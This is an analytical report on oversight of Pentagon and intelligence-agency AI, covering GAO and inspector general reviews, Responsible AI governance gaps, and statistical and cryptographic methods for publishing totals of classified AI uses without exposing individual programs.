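The Pentagon's AI count has fallen by almost half since 2021, far more likely because the units changed than because the Pentagon cut its AI work. Several research projects may feed one use case, and an "activity" could be either a project or a use case. Officials told GAO that the count of 378 came from the data available at the time, that they were seeking more data, and that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

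### The missing rulebook

The Pentagon's inspector general next examined the office of the department's chief AI officer (CDAO), which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was originally meant to cover both the rules the office wrote and the AI it bought and built. The evaluators found the rules so incomplete that they limited the evaluation to strategy and policy and said they would consider covering the office's AI in a future one.

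The evaluators read draft documents and meeting records and interviewed officials. The deputy defense secretary had ordered a charter for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by June 1, 2022. Two years after that deadline, the charter was still a draft, as were the detailed instruction meant to accompany it and the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policies. The CDAO's staff and the department's chief information officer, who runs its computer systems, were also confused about who was responsible for what.

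The CDAO's office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It sent the inspector general its newly approved plan for the strategy, which resolved one of the recommendations, and said the instruction was forthcoming. The charter was issued in November 2024, the same month as the evaluation, but became outdated in August 2025, when the department moved the CDAO's office from the deputy secretary to the undersecretary for research and engineering and ordered a new charter. A year later, officials told GAO that they expected to finish the charter update and a companion directive by April 2027.

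The charter matters because the CDAO's office has to gather the figures for any total of AI uses or waivers from the Army, the Navy and dozens of other organizations. If its authority is unsettled, the office may struggle to get an answer from a command that ignores its request. A reader could learn of this problem from the evaluation but not from a count.

On June 29, 2026, the inspector general announced the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) in a single sentence that gave no scope or completion date. The title suggests it will check whether the department carried out earlier recommendations. The evaluation may not include the postponed review of how the office buys and builds AI.

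### Ten projects and a council that stopped meeting

GAO looked more closely at individual systems in its October 2026 review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on six tenets from a May 2021 memo, including oversight, testing and the workforce. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying the memo is "not a department instruction". The tenets are therefore advice, and a project can depart from them without breaking a rule.

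Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten military organizations about one AI use case each, and updated its summaries of the cases through March 2026. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The systems included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. GAO warned that the ten cases don't represent the whole Defense Department.

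Every organization had taken at least one step toward the tenet on governance, but officials for four of the ten systems said that none of the requirements matched the tenets. In the Pentagon, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system must be able to do, so the developers of those four systems had no formal instruction to build in the tenets. Seven officials said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse these gaps.

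Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The four answers are arguably more worrying, though NPR treats the six as a warning. A team that has found no risks in, say, a target recognition system may not have looked very hard. If the Pentagon published a total of "systems with identified risks", offices that searched carefully would add more to it than careless ones.

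The survey answers also include explanations that a total would omit. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review. The CDAO's office offers a voluntary toolkit for comparing a project with the department's ethical principles and tracking improvements. If the Marines meant that toolkit, teams working on secret systems could not have used it on their own networks. A count of classified systems that had completed the toolkit would then be close to zero, and readers might blame program managers for negligence when the software was unavailable. The Air Force said its contractors' proprietary models gave it too little information about their data and algorithms, a problem that fits what Deeks calls the inner black box.

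GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum where military organizations exchange information about responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four organizations said they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The CDAO's office blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The second may have been the work of complying with M-24-10, in which case one oversight duty took staff time from another. The gap began at about the time the CDAO reported zero waivers, when the department needed a place to agree on which systems the policy covered.

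The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. The division that supports it is very small. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but the CDAO's office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current reorganization. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

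In an email, the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, a charter for the council and a solution to the staffing problem. It had carried out neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after publication. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's stated priorities give more reason to doubt that it will. In a January speech, he complained about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department's AI strategy from the same month also changes the meaning of Responsible AI, which GAO notes is now to use models free from vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If the Pentagon ever publishes how many of its systems follow Responsible AI, readers will need to know which definition it used.

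### One sentence on the NSA

Reviewers have also examined AI at the NSA but have published much less about it. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation in August 2020, ended it in July 2021 and restarted it a month later as a joint project with the NSA's inspector general, according to Inside Defense. The evaluators were to assess whether the NSA followed Pentagon and intelligence guidance when it built AI into signals intelligence, the interception of communications. They finished in October 2022. The web page for the DoD Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the title, the date and the word "Classified", and refers readers to the office's freedom of information reading room for a copy, but does not summarize the findings.

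The NSA's inspector general then did an audit that Congress had required in the intelligence provisions of the fiscal 2023 defense act. The auditors asked how the NSA was developing and adopting AI to improve intelligence work and whether this was consistent with the principles in the act, how far the agency had carried out the act's AI provisions, and what was preventing faster adoption. Congress did not expressly require them to examine the systems' error rates.

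The NSA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarizes the audit's findings in one sentence. The agency's AI governance was "still evolving", and the auditors saw ways to strengthen its oversight. The NSA agreed with the recommendations, but the public version doesn't list them. The same report is more specific about a senior employee who misused a government travel card about 31 times, for a total of $9,433.69. Protecting the names of secret AI programs is a good reason to withhold most of an audit, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know how many recommendations there were or whether any concerned Americans' data.

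An audit of the FBI shows that a fuller account is possible. The same defense act required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI, and the 34-page audit is public. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* describes its findings in strong terms, citing ethical dilemmas and gaps in regulation. The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, because more of the FBI's work is ordinary policing that it can discuss openly. No public version of a similar CIA audit is known, but such an audit may well exist, since the CIA's inspector general reports in secret to the agency's director and the intelligence committees.

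GAO's March 2022 review discloses more than a single sentence but less than the full text. It is the public version of a sensitive report from the month before, without the details that the Pentagon asked GAO to remove. In it, GAO scored nine Pentagon strategies and plans related to AI against a standard list of what a good strategy contains. None fully covered risk, and five left it out. None fully accounted for the money and staff required. One of the nine, the Navy's plan, is secret. So is the department-wide strategy from 2018, which GAO scored separately, together with its public summary. The 2018 strategy identified the risks of AI but not how to reduce them.

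These scores are also totals, but unlike those that agencies publish about themselves, they come from a reviewer outside the Pentagon who read the documents, applied the same criteria to each and published how many fell short. An inspector general could do the same for the NSA's AI systems, reporting, for example, that 14 of 20 had a recent accuracy test, without naming any of them.

### How officials can stop a review

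The law lets the heads of some agencies stop certain audits and investigations by their own inspectors general. The defense secretary has authority over those that require access to intelligence, counterintelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other subjects, and may prohibit one after deciding that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell several committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons. Most of the Pentagon's riskiest AI would fall under one of these subjects. A system that ranks targets draws on operational plans, and one that sorts intercepted messages handles intelligence.

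The CIA director has a similar power to protect "vital national security interests" and must explain its use to the intelligence committees within seven days. Those reasons can be secret, and neither law requires a public notice. The duty to notify Congress probably discourages casual use, since a secretary who blocked an AI audit would alert the committees most likely to ask about it. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a review was blocked or ended for routine reasons. The evaluation of the NSA that stopped in July 2021 and resumed in August seems to have stopped for a routine reason, perhaps because it overlapped with work by the NSA's own watchdog.

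Each department could help by publishing how many reviews its head prohibited each year. The number would usually be zero, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing secret. Inspectors general already do something similar. The NSA inspector general's semiannual report stated that the agency had not tried to interfere, refused or delayed access to records, or restricted the office's budget. That report of zero interference is more credible than the CDAO's zero because it comes from the office that would have been interfered with.

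GAO has limited access to intelligence activities. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department argued in 1988 that Congress meant its intelligence committees, not GAO, to oversee such activities. A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO, but made a large exception for "core" work such as collection operations, analysis and intelligence funding. Under that directive, GAO could probably review how an intelligence agency buys an AI system for payroll, but not one that translates intercepted calls. GAO did get answers from two intelligence agencies, both part of the Pentagon, for its October 2026 review, but the NSA and the CIA were not among the ten organizations included.

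A president can also remove the inspector general. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, released the evaluation of the CDAO's office, called it "an important first step" and expected to do more work on AI. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general by email, effective immediately. A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons for each removal, and Trump had given neither. Eight of the dismissed officials, including Storch, sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, partly because Trump could give the notice and remove them again.

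If that reasoning holds, a president risks little by ignoring the notice requirement. The effect on AI oversight is harder to establish. The Pentagon inspector general's next publicly known AI evaluation was announced about 17 months after the dismissals, though the office may have done secret work in the meantime. The office has remained willing to criticize the Pentagon, finding in 2026 that the department might be violating its own policy on civilian casualties. Even so, an inspector general who plans a two-year review of a system that the White House is eager to deploy now knows that the president can dismiss them without notice.

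### Time and technical skill

Military AI is changing quickly, so slow reviews can be out of date by the time they are published. GAO worked on its Responsible AI review from September 2024 to October 2026. It sent out its survey before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil and before eight companies agreed to put their models on classified networks, so the published answers predate the department's most widely used AI tools. The evaluation of the CDAO's office relied on information that was five months old at publication.

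Oversight offices also review many subjects besides AI. In the six months when it issued its AI audit, the NSA's inspector general completed two other audits, four evaluations and six inspections, on subjects from promotions to safety training for climbers. The office had an acting head, and 228 of its recommendations were still open.

The technical problem of testing a model's reliability may be harder to solve by hiring. In the 2007 audit of national security letters, investigators could find a wrong number by comparing a letter with its database entry. To find out whether a targeting model is reliable, reviewers would need test images with known answers, access to the version in use and enough understanding to tell a rare mistake from a systematic one. GAO's 2021 framework for such work gives auditors questions on data, performance and monitoring as well as governance. The published military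 reviews have dealt mostly with governance, which auditors can check by reading documents and asking who is in charge.

The Pentagon is short of the same skills. GAO recommended that it use consistent terms to plan for its AI workforce. The department only partly agreed, and the recommendation was still open in 2026. Three officials could not tell GAO whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. If nobody does, later auditors will have no monitoring records to review.

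An agency's agreement with a review does not reliably predict what it will do afterward. By August 2026 the Pentagon had met, to GAO's satisfaction, six of the seven recommendations GAO made in March 2022. One of the six called for a roadmap to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon wrote the roadmap, then later shut the platform down and replaced it with other tools. GAO reasonably counted the recommendation as met. The seventh recommendation, on who is responsible for what, remains open after more than four years.

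## Methods for publishing a total without revealing its parts

The NSA's inspector general withheld even the number of recommendations in its AI audit. Agencies usually defend withholding such information with the mosaic argument, which officials also use against publishing surveillance counts. They are sometimes right, and it is partly possible to calculate when. Statistical agencies have a similar problem, because a table about a small county can expose one person's income or one company's payroll. Their methods for preventing this are called disclosure limitation, or disclosure avoidance.

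### When harmless facts add up

Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, a budget line, a job advertisement and a shipping notice may each reveal little, but together could show that an agency is building a particular sensor at a particular base. The Supreme Court endorsed the idea in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. Lower courts still quote its remark that a fact may look trivial to outsiders but not to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* reproduces a passage in which one court does so.

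Executive Order 13526, published in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that itself warrants classification. To classify information, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Where practicable, officials should put a small amount of secret material in a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate, much as an agency could publish a total and keep the underlying list secret.

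The compilation rule does not quite fit a count of secret AI uses, because each use is already classified and the question is whether their sum must be too. The rule would apply more directly if an agency had published several totals and someone put them side by side.

David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005, when agencies were asserting it more aggressively after the September 11 attacks. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but found that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An official who says that a total of 41 would complete an adversary's picture cannot name the other pieces without revealing them, so a judge cannot tell whether the claim is true. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) similarly describes the theory as uncontroversial as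 a statement about the world, but says the government usually offers it as an argument for withholding something.

A manual on classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists rejects the compilation rule as unnecessary. It argues that if several facts together reveal a secret, officials should have classified at least one of them from the start. This assumes that whoever classifies the first fact can foresee the others.

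Pozen proposed disclosing secret activities in general terms, without their specifics, according to Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010). Pozen was worried about "deep" secrets, which the public does not know exist and so cannot ask about. A published total reveals that such secrets exist. If readers know that an agency has 41 classified AI uses, they can ask how many have passed a test.

Once an agency says which numbers it would publish, anyone can test part of the mosaic argument by calculating what those numbers reveal about a single program.

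### Blanks and rounded numbers

Suppose four agencies, A, B, C and D, run 18, 11, 9 and 3 classified AI uses, for a total of 41. Officials worry most about D, a small agency with a narrow mission. Someone who learned that D's count had risen from 2 to 3 might guess what the new system was for.

The simplest protection is suppression, which means leaving D's cell blank. It fails if the agencies still publish the total and the other three counts, because 41 − 18 − 11 − 9 = 3. They therefore have to hide a second number. If C is also blank, a reader can work out only that C and D have 12 uses between them.

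Hiding a second count may still reveal more than it seems to. Suppose the agencies have announced that they hide any count from one to four, plus the next smallest count to protect it. If the two hidden counts add up to 12, a reader can deduce that one is between 1 and 4 and the other between 8 and 11. Anyone who knows that D is the small agency can tell which is which. A foreign service with a source inside agency C can subtract C's nine from 12 and learn that D's count is three. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes the same weakness in business statistics. If a county has two breweries and the government publishes their combined number of employees, each owner can subtract their own and learn the competitor's.

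Rounding keeps every cell filled. Rounded to the nearest five, the counts are 20, 10, 10 and 5, and the total is 40. The rounded counts add up to 45, and a careful reader can use that mismatch to narrow down the true counts. There are 625 combinations of four whole numbers that round to 20, 10, 10 and 5, but only 121 of them have a sum that rounds to 40. D is exactly 3 in 52 of those 121. If every combination is equally likely, publishing the total raises the chance that D is 3 from 20% to 43%. The agencies could avoid this by publishing only the rounded counts or only the rounded total.

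Rounding also badly distorts small numbers. It raises D's count by two-thirds, from 3 to 5, and would reduce a single waiver to zero, which a reader would take as good news.

### Bands, and what Twitter could not publish

A band is a range, such as 0–99, that an agency or company publishes instead of an exact number. The United States has used bands to report on secret surveillance since 2014. Before then, the government treated any total of the national security demands a company had received as classified. After the Snowden disclosures, it let companies publish broad ranges, and in 2015 Congress put an expanded version of the scheme into law. Under the U.S. Code, a company that receives national security letters or FISA orders can choose one of four reporting formats.

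| Width of band | Frequency | Detail allowed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately, with some breakdown by legal authority | 180 days for FISA orders |
| 500 | Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately | 180 days for FISA orders |
| 250 | Twice a year | All demands combined | None |
| 100 | Once a year | All demands combined | One year |

A company can report in a narrower band if it gives up detail or waits longer. When it receives its first FISA order for a new kind of service, it must wait 540 days to report the order in either of the two most detailed formats, presumably so that the service's users do not learn at once that surveillance has begun.

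Every set of bands starts at zero, so a company that received no demands and one that received 99 can both report 0–99. A rise from 0–99 to 100–199 could mean anything from one extra demand to 199. Even the narrowest legal band would put each of the four agencies, and their total, at 0–99, so readers would learn nothing they could not have guessed.

Twitter wanted to publish more, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013 that gave exact numbers, including any zeros. It also proposed narrower bands that began at one, so that readers could tell whether the number was zero. The FBI refused to allow specific numbers, fractions or percentages, though Twitter could write that the share of users affected was "infinitesimally small". Twitter sued that October and lost its appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), almost nine years after drafting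 the report.

An FBI official gave the government's reasons in an unclassified statement. Yearly changes would show whether the FBI was paying more attention to a platform. Separate figures for different types of order would show whether it was collecting the contents of messages or only records about them. Terrorists and spies could infer from a zero that a platform might be safe. If Twitter published such details, other companies would follow, and an adversary could compare all their figures. This mosaic argument is much better than usual because the FBI specified the pieces and explained how someone would use them.

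The judges relied mainly on a classified version of the statement, which Twitter never saw. The government refused to show it to Twitter's lead lawyer, even after his background check had gone well, because he had no "need to know". One of the three judges thought the unclassified statement was enough to decide the case. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Twitter in court, called the decision "disappointing" and "dangerous". Outsiders can judge the general reasoning, which is sound for a single platform, but they can't judge whether decade-old figures would still have helped anybody.

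ODNI publishes the national number of surveillance targets, with yearly changes, because that figure does not reveal which service an adversary should avoid. This practice suggests that a total for AI systems across many agencies would be safer to publish than a count of targeting systems at one small agency, which is more like a count of the surveillance requests Twitter received.

### Subtracting one total from another

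Two totals that are each safe to publish can reveal information when readers compare them. If the four agencies publish an exact total of 41 this year and 42 next year, and a newspaper has meanwhile reported that D hired an AI contractor, readers can attribute the increase to D. Rounding to the nearest five does not solve this. When the true total rises from 42 to 43, the published figure rises from 40 to 45, so the change looks five times as large as it is, and anyone following the series can infer the true total almost exactly.

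Totals that overlap within a single year can also give a program away. Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, and several colleagues who signed the same essay demonstrate it with breweries and bottling companies. It works equally well with secret software. Suppose agencies C and D each have one targeting system and one translation system, and the government publishes these totals of users:

- 150 for agency C's two systems
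- 130 for agency D's two systems
- 110 for the two targeting systems
- 170 for the two translation systems
- 100 for the two systems built by contractors

Every total covers two systems, so an official checking them one at a time might approve each. But suppose the public knows that contractors built C's targeting system and D's translation system. Adding C's total to the contractors' total and subtracting the translation total gives 150 + 100 − 170 = 80, which is twice the number of people who use C's targeting system, so that system has 40 users. This number could not be worked out from the other four totals alone.

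This is an arithmetic form of the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, and here that fear is justified. An office that publishes totals can keep a list of every figure it has released and use a computer to test each new one against the list in seconds before publication. The test can't account for what a foreign intelligence service has learned from its own spies.

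### Adding random noise

Differential privacy deals with that problem by limiting what any reader can learn about one record, whatever else the reader knows. An agency adds a random number, called noise, to each count before publishing it.

The definition compares two databases that are identical except that one of them includes a certain program. A publishing method M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of databases x and y and every set of possible results S,

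P[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(y) is in S].

Here P is a probability and e is about 2.718. At ε = 1, no published result can be more than 2.718 times as likely with the program as without it. A smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer together and protects the program better.

The standard method for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change one program can make to the count, divided by ε. One program changes a simple count by one, so the scale is 1/ε. The noise is then within ±3/ε about 95% of the time, which is ±3 at ε = 1 and ±30 at ε = 0.1.

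Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 50% chance, or one-to-one odds, that agency D runs a particular program. At ε = 1, the published count can multiply or divide those odds by at most 2.718, so the analyst's estimate stays between about 27% (1/3.718) and 73% (2.718/3.718). These limits hold even if the analyst has a list of all the other programs. This is the best available answer to the mosaic theory because it does not require anyone to guess what else the adversary knows.

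| What the agencies publish | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 18 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 41 |
| Two cells suppressed | 18 | 11 | – | – | 41 |
| Rounded to fives | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Bands of ten | 10–19 | 10–19 | 0–9 | 0–9 | 40–49 |
| Noise at ε = 1 (one possible draw) | 19 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 43 |
| Noise at ε = 0.1 (one possible draw) | 11 | 23 | 5 | 24 | 63 |

In the two rows with noise, the total is the sum of the four noisy counts, because publishing a separate noisy total would weaken the protection. At ε = 1 the table is still useful because a reader can see that A has the most uses and D very few, although the errors accumulate and the total is reliable only to within about ±6. At ε = 0.1 the noise is too large for the table to be useful. D's published count would be below zero 37% of the time, and D would appear to have more uses than A about one time in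 five.

The privacy losses also add up. If the agencies publish the table every year for five years with fresh noise at ε = 1, a program that runs throughout has a total ε of 5. The analyst's 50% could then rise to 99% in the worst case. Repeated publication increases the risk because averaging several years of figures tends to cancel out the random errors.

| ε for each yearly report | 95% of the noise falls within | Highest belief after one report, from 50% | Highest belief after five reports |
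|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.5 | ±6 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.2 | ±15 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.1 | ±30 | 52% | 62% |

To keep the limit at 73% over five years, the agencies would have to add noise of ±15 every year to a table whose largest entry is 18. They could instead publish one report every five years with noise of ±3. This would give the same overall protection and much more accurate figures, but readers might not learn for years that waivers had tripled.

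Unlike suppression, this method does not weaken when outsiders know how it works. An agency can publish its value of ε and the shape of the noise, as long as it keeps the random draws secret. Cryptographers have wanted this property since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if its design was stolen. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the principle from Kerckhoffs to current debates about AI. Secret programs could also publish the size of the noise, which would help readers tell a real change from a random one.

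The US standards agency NIST calls differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. The agency's guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help buyers judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person.

### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

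The best-known use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. Since 1990, the Census Bureau has altered its published data to protect people, according to its *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance*. Its older method, swapping, exchanged the records of similar households in different places. In December 2018 the bureau announced the change to differential privacy, which deliberately makes the small-area figures from the 2020 count slightly inaccurate.

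Opponents object to the noise that differential privacy adds to census counts. In April 2026 Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction" and told states to draw political maps from it, according to Columbia Gorge News. Part of this complaint is fair, because a village that counts its own residents may find that the official number does not match, and nobody can tell the village how much of the gap is noise. The group also objects, in a passage Dwork quotes, that under differential privacy a citizenship question on the census could not establish the status of individuals. Dwork replies that the law already forbids publishing data that would identify any individual's answers.

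The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, issued on June 4, 2026, banned noise, including swapping and differential privacy, in the published statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Statisticians may still "coarsen" data by rounding, grouping or using ranges, and may suppress figures as a last resort, but these are the methods that failed for agency D.

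The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) says the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey of households. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that bureau leaders said at a conference in Boston on August 2 that they were not discontinuing any products. But they also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) says the order left most decisions for later, including which products it covers.

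The order does not apply to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, but Russell Vought, who founded the policy group that attacked the census method, also writes the government's AI reporting rules as budget director. Last year he proposed republishing the 2020 results without differential privacy, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). His office seems very unlikely to ask the Pentagon for deliberately noisy counts of AI waivers.

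Even without the politics, the census is an imperfect model. An error of three is negligible in a city of 100,000 people, but in a table with 41 entries it can double an agency's count.

### A program is not a person

Census methods are designed to protect people and, under the same confidentiality rules, businesses. Aggregate reporting on classified AI has to protect programs, which differ from people and businesses in several ways.

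A person appears in a census once, but a program might appear in the total many times, because one shared model can support targeting, translation and logistics, and an agency might count each as a use. If a single program can add up to ten uses to the total, the noise has to be ten times as large to hide it, or ±30 even at ε = 1. The agencies could reduce the noise needed by counting each program once, but the total would then be a poorer measure of how widely they use AI. Economic statistics are probably a better guide than the census because they face a similar problem, since one factory can employ half a town.

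A single order from the defense secretary may also create several programs at once. If it creates five, an analyst who suspects the order exists will look for a change of five in the total. Differential privacy that protects one program at ε = 1 protects the group of five only at ε = 5, a weaker guarantee.

A more basic problem is that differential privacy hides whether any one record is present but deliberately reveals the approximate total. That suits a census, whose purpose is to publish totals. But the FBI objected to Twitter's report because it feared adversaries would learn the "extent, scope, and reach" of surveillance on the platform, not because the report would identify a particular suspect. A noisy figure of 43 would reveal that almost as well as the exact 41. Noise cannot help officials who want to hide the size of an AI program as well as its contents, and they should have to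 argue openly for keeping the size secret.

Finally, the Pentagon has a stake in how many safeguards it has waived, whereas the Census Bureau has no stake in whether a village has 300 residents or 303. Noise gives an agency with a stake in the total a ready excuse for any discrepancy that an outsider finds. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies and public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions about people can use legitimate reasons for secrecy to shield self-serving choices, so regulators shouldn't accept those reasons at face value. Their article is about matters such as hiring and lending, but the incentive to hide such choices is the same.

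### One waiver

Small numbers are the hardest to protect and often matter most to an overseer. If agencies publish waiver totals, as the 2024 framework required, the change from zero to one is the most important in the series, while a change from 30 to 31 matters little.

Every method in the table hides the difference between zero waivers and one. Rounding to the nearest five turns one into zero, a band of 0–9 covers both, and suppression leaves a blank. With noise at ε = 1, a reader who was 50% confident that the waiver exists can become at most 73% confident. The methods can't avoid this, because an adversary asking whether a program exists and a citizen asking whether a waiver exists are asking the same kind of question, and a method that blocks one answer also blocks the other.

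But an exact count often reveals less than it seems to. Suppose the four agencies disclose that one of their 41 uses has a waiver. A reader with no other information would give each use a 1 in 41 chance, or 2.4%, of having it. The disclosure does not confirm that any particular program exists. If agency D, which has three uses, reports alone that one has a waiver, the chance for each is one in three, and guessing becomes worthwhile. So the size of the group matters much more than the number of waivers, and the case for hiding a small count is weak when the group is large and publicly acknowledged.

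### Pooling, waiting and sharing with cleared readers

This makes pooling the most promising option for waivers. Several agencies could jointly publish one exact total alongside their number of high-impact uses. "One waiver among 41 uses" would be more informative than a noisy or rounded count from each agency, but outsiders couldn't tell which agency to question, and an agency with a bad record could hide among careful ones for years. The pool also has to stay the same from year to year. If agency D left and the number of uses fell from 41 to 38, everyone would know D's count.

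Delaying publication helps protect secrets that become less sensitive with time. An agency could publish this year's exact numbers in 2028, when a temporary operation might be over. For comparison, the classification order keeps secrets classified for ten years by default if they have no earlier expiry date. A delay does little to protect a program that will run for a decade. It also greatly weakens oversight when a waiver lasts at most a year, as it did under the 2024 framework, because the agency would have renewed the waiver or let it lapse by the time the public heard of it.

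Rates have some of the same appeal, and Cofone and Strandburg regard error rates as information that institutions can usually release without exposing how a system works. An agency could say that its translation models misread 4% of test sentences without saying how many models it has. But a precise rate from a small group can reveal the group's size. Suppose the four agencies publish no counts and announce only that 73.2% of their uses passed an accuracy test. The only fraction with a denominator below 56 that rounds to 73.2% is 30/41, so anyone who knows that the agencies have at most a few dozen uses can infer that the total is 41. Reporting "about three-quarters" would have concealed the total and been nearly as informative.

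The last option is to give different readers different versions. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this generally, since the public, competitors and the people affected need different facts. Congress already does it for surveillance. The public gets the number of FBI searches for Americans once a year, while the U.S. Code requires the FBI to report the number to the intelligence and judiciary committees every quarter. For AI, the public might see one pooled total of waivers, while the committees and inspectors general would get exact numbers for each agency and the reasons for every waiver. They could also check the public total against the secret numbers and confirm in an unclassified letter that it is correct.

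That check would also need to cover any noise. An agency that wanted a low number could draw the noise twenty times and publish the lowest result, and no reader could detect this from the published figure. An inspector general could catch it only if the agency had to fix the random draw before it knew the count and keep a record of both.

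## Cryptographic proofs and sample audits of secret counts

An agency can redraw its random noise until the total looks good unless it has to fix the draw before it knows the count. A cryptographic commitment is a standard way to fix a number in advance without revealing it. Two other tools, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation, build on the same idea. Rounding, bands and differential privacy hide the items behind a total, while these three tools help outsiders test whether the total matches the secret records.

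### Sealing, adding and proving

A commitment works like a sealed envelope whose owner can't change the contents. The agency joins a record to a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes only the string. Outsiders can't work back from the string to the record, and the agency can't find a different record that gives the same string. The random number prevents a spy from hashing the words "waiver" and "no waiver" to see which result matches. To open the commitment, the agency hands over the record and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

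Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose the four agencies with 18, 11, 9 and 3 classified AI uses want to publish their total. Each splits its count into four random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Only the last two digits of any sum matter, so agency A can split 18 into 52, 7, 90 and 69, which add up to 218.

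| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D | Last two digits of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of A's count | 52 | 7 | 90 | 69 | 18 |
| Pieces of B's count | 33 | 80 | 14 | 84 | 11 |
| Pieces of C's count | 61 | 25 | 48 | 75 | 09 |
| Pieces of D's count | 5 | 97 | 36 | 65 | 03 |
| Announced by each agency | 51 | 09 | 88 | 93 | 41 |

Each agency adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The four announced numbers give the right total, 41, and no agency has seen another's count. But if agency D enters 2 instead of 3, the total comes out as 40 and nobody notices.

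A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The check always accepts a true statement and almost never accepts a false one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a pipeline company that proves whether its network contains a known software flaw. The company keeps the scan of its network and sends the government a yes or no, along with a small file that the government can check. The guarantee holds only if the scan is complete and accurate.

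### A public log for secret court orders

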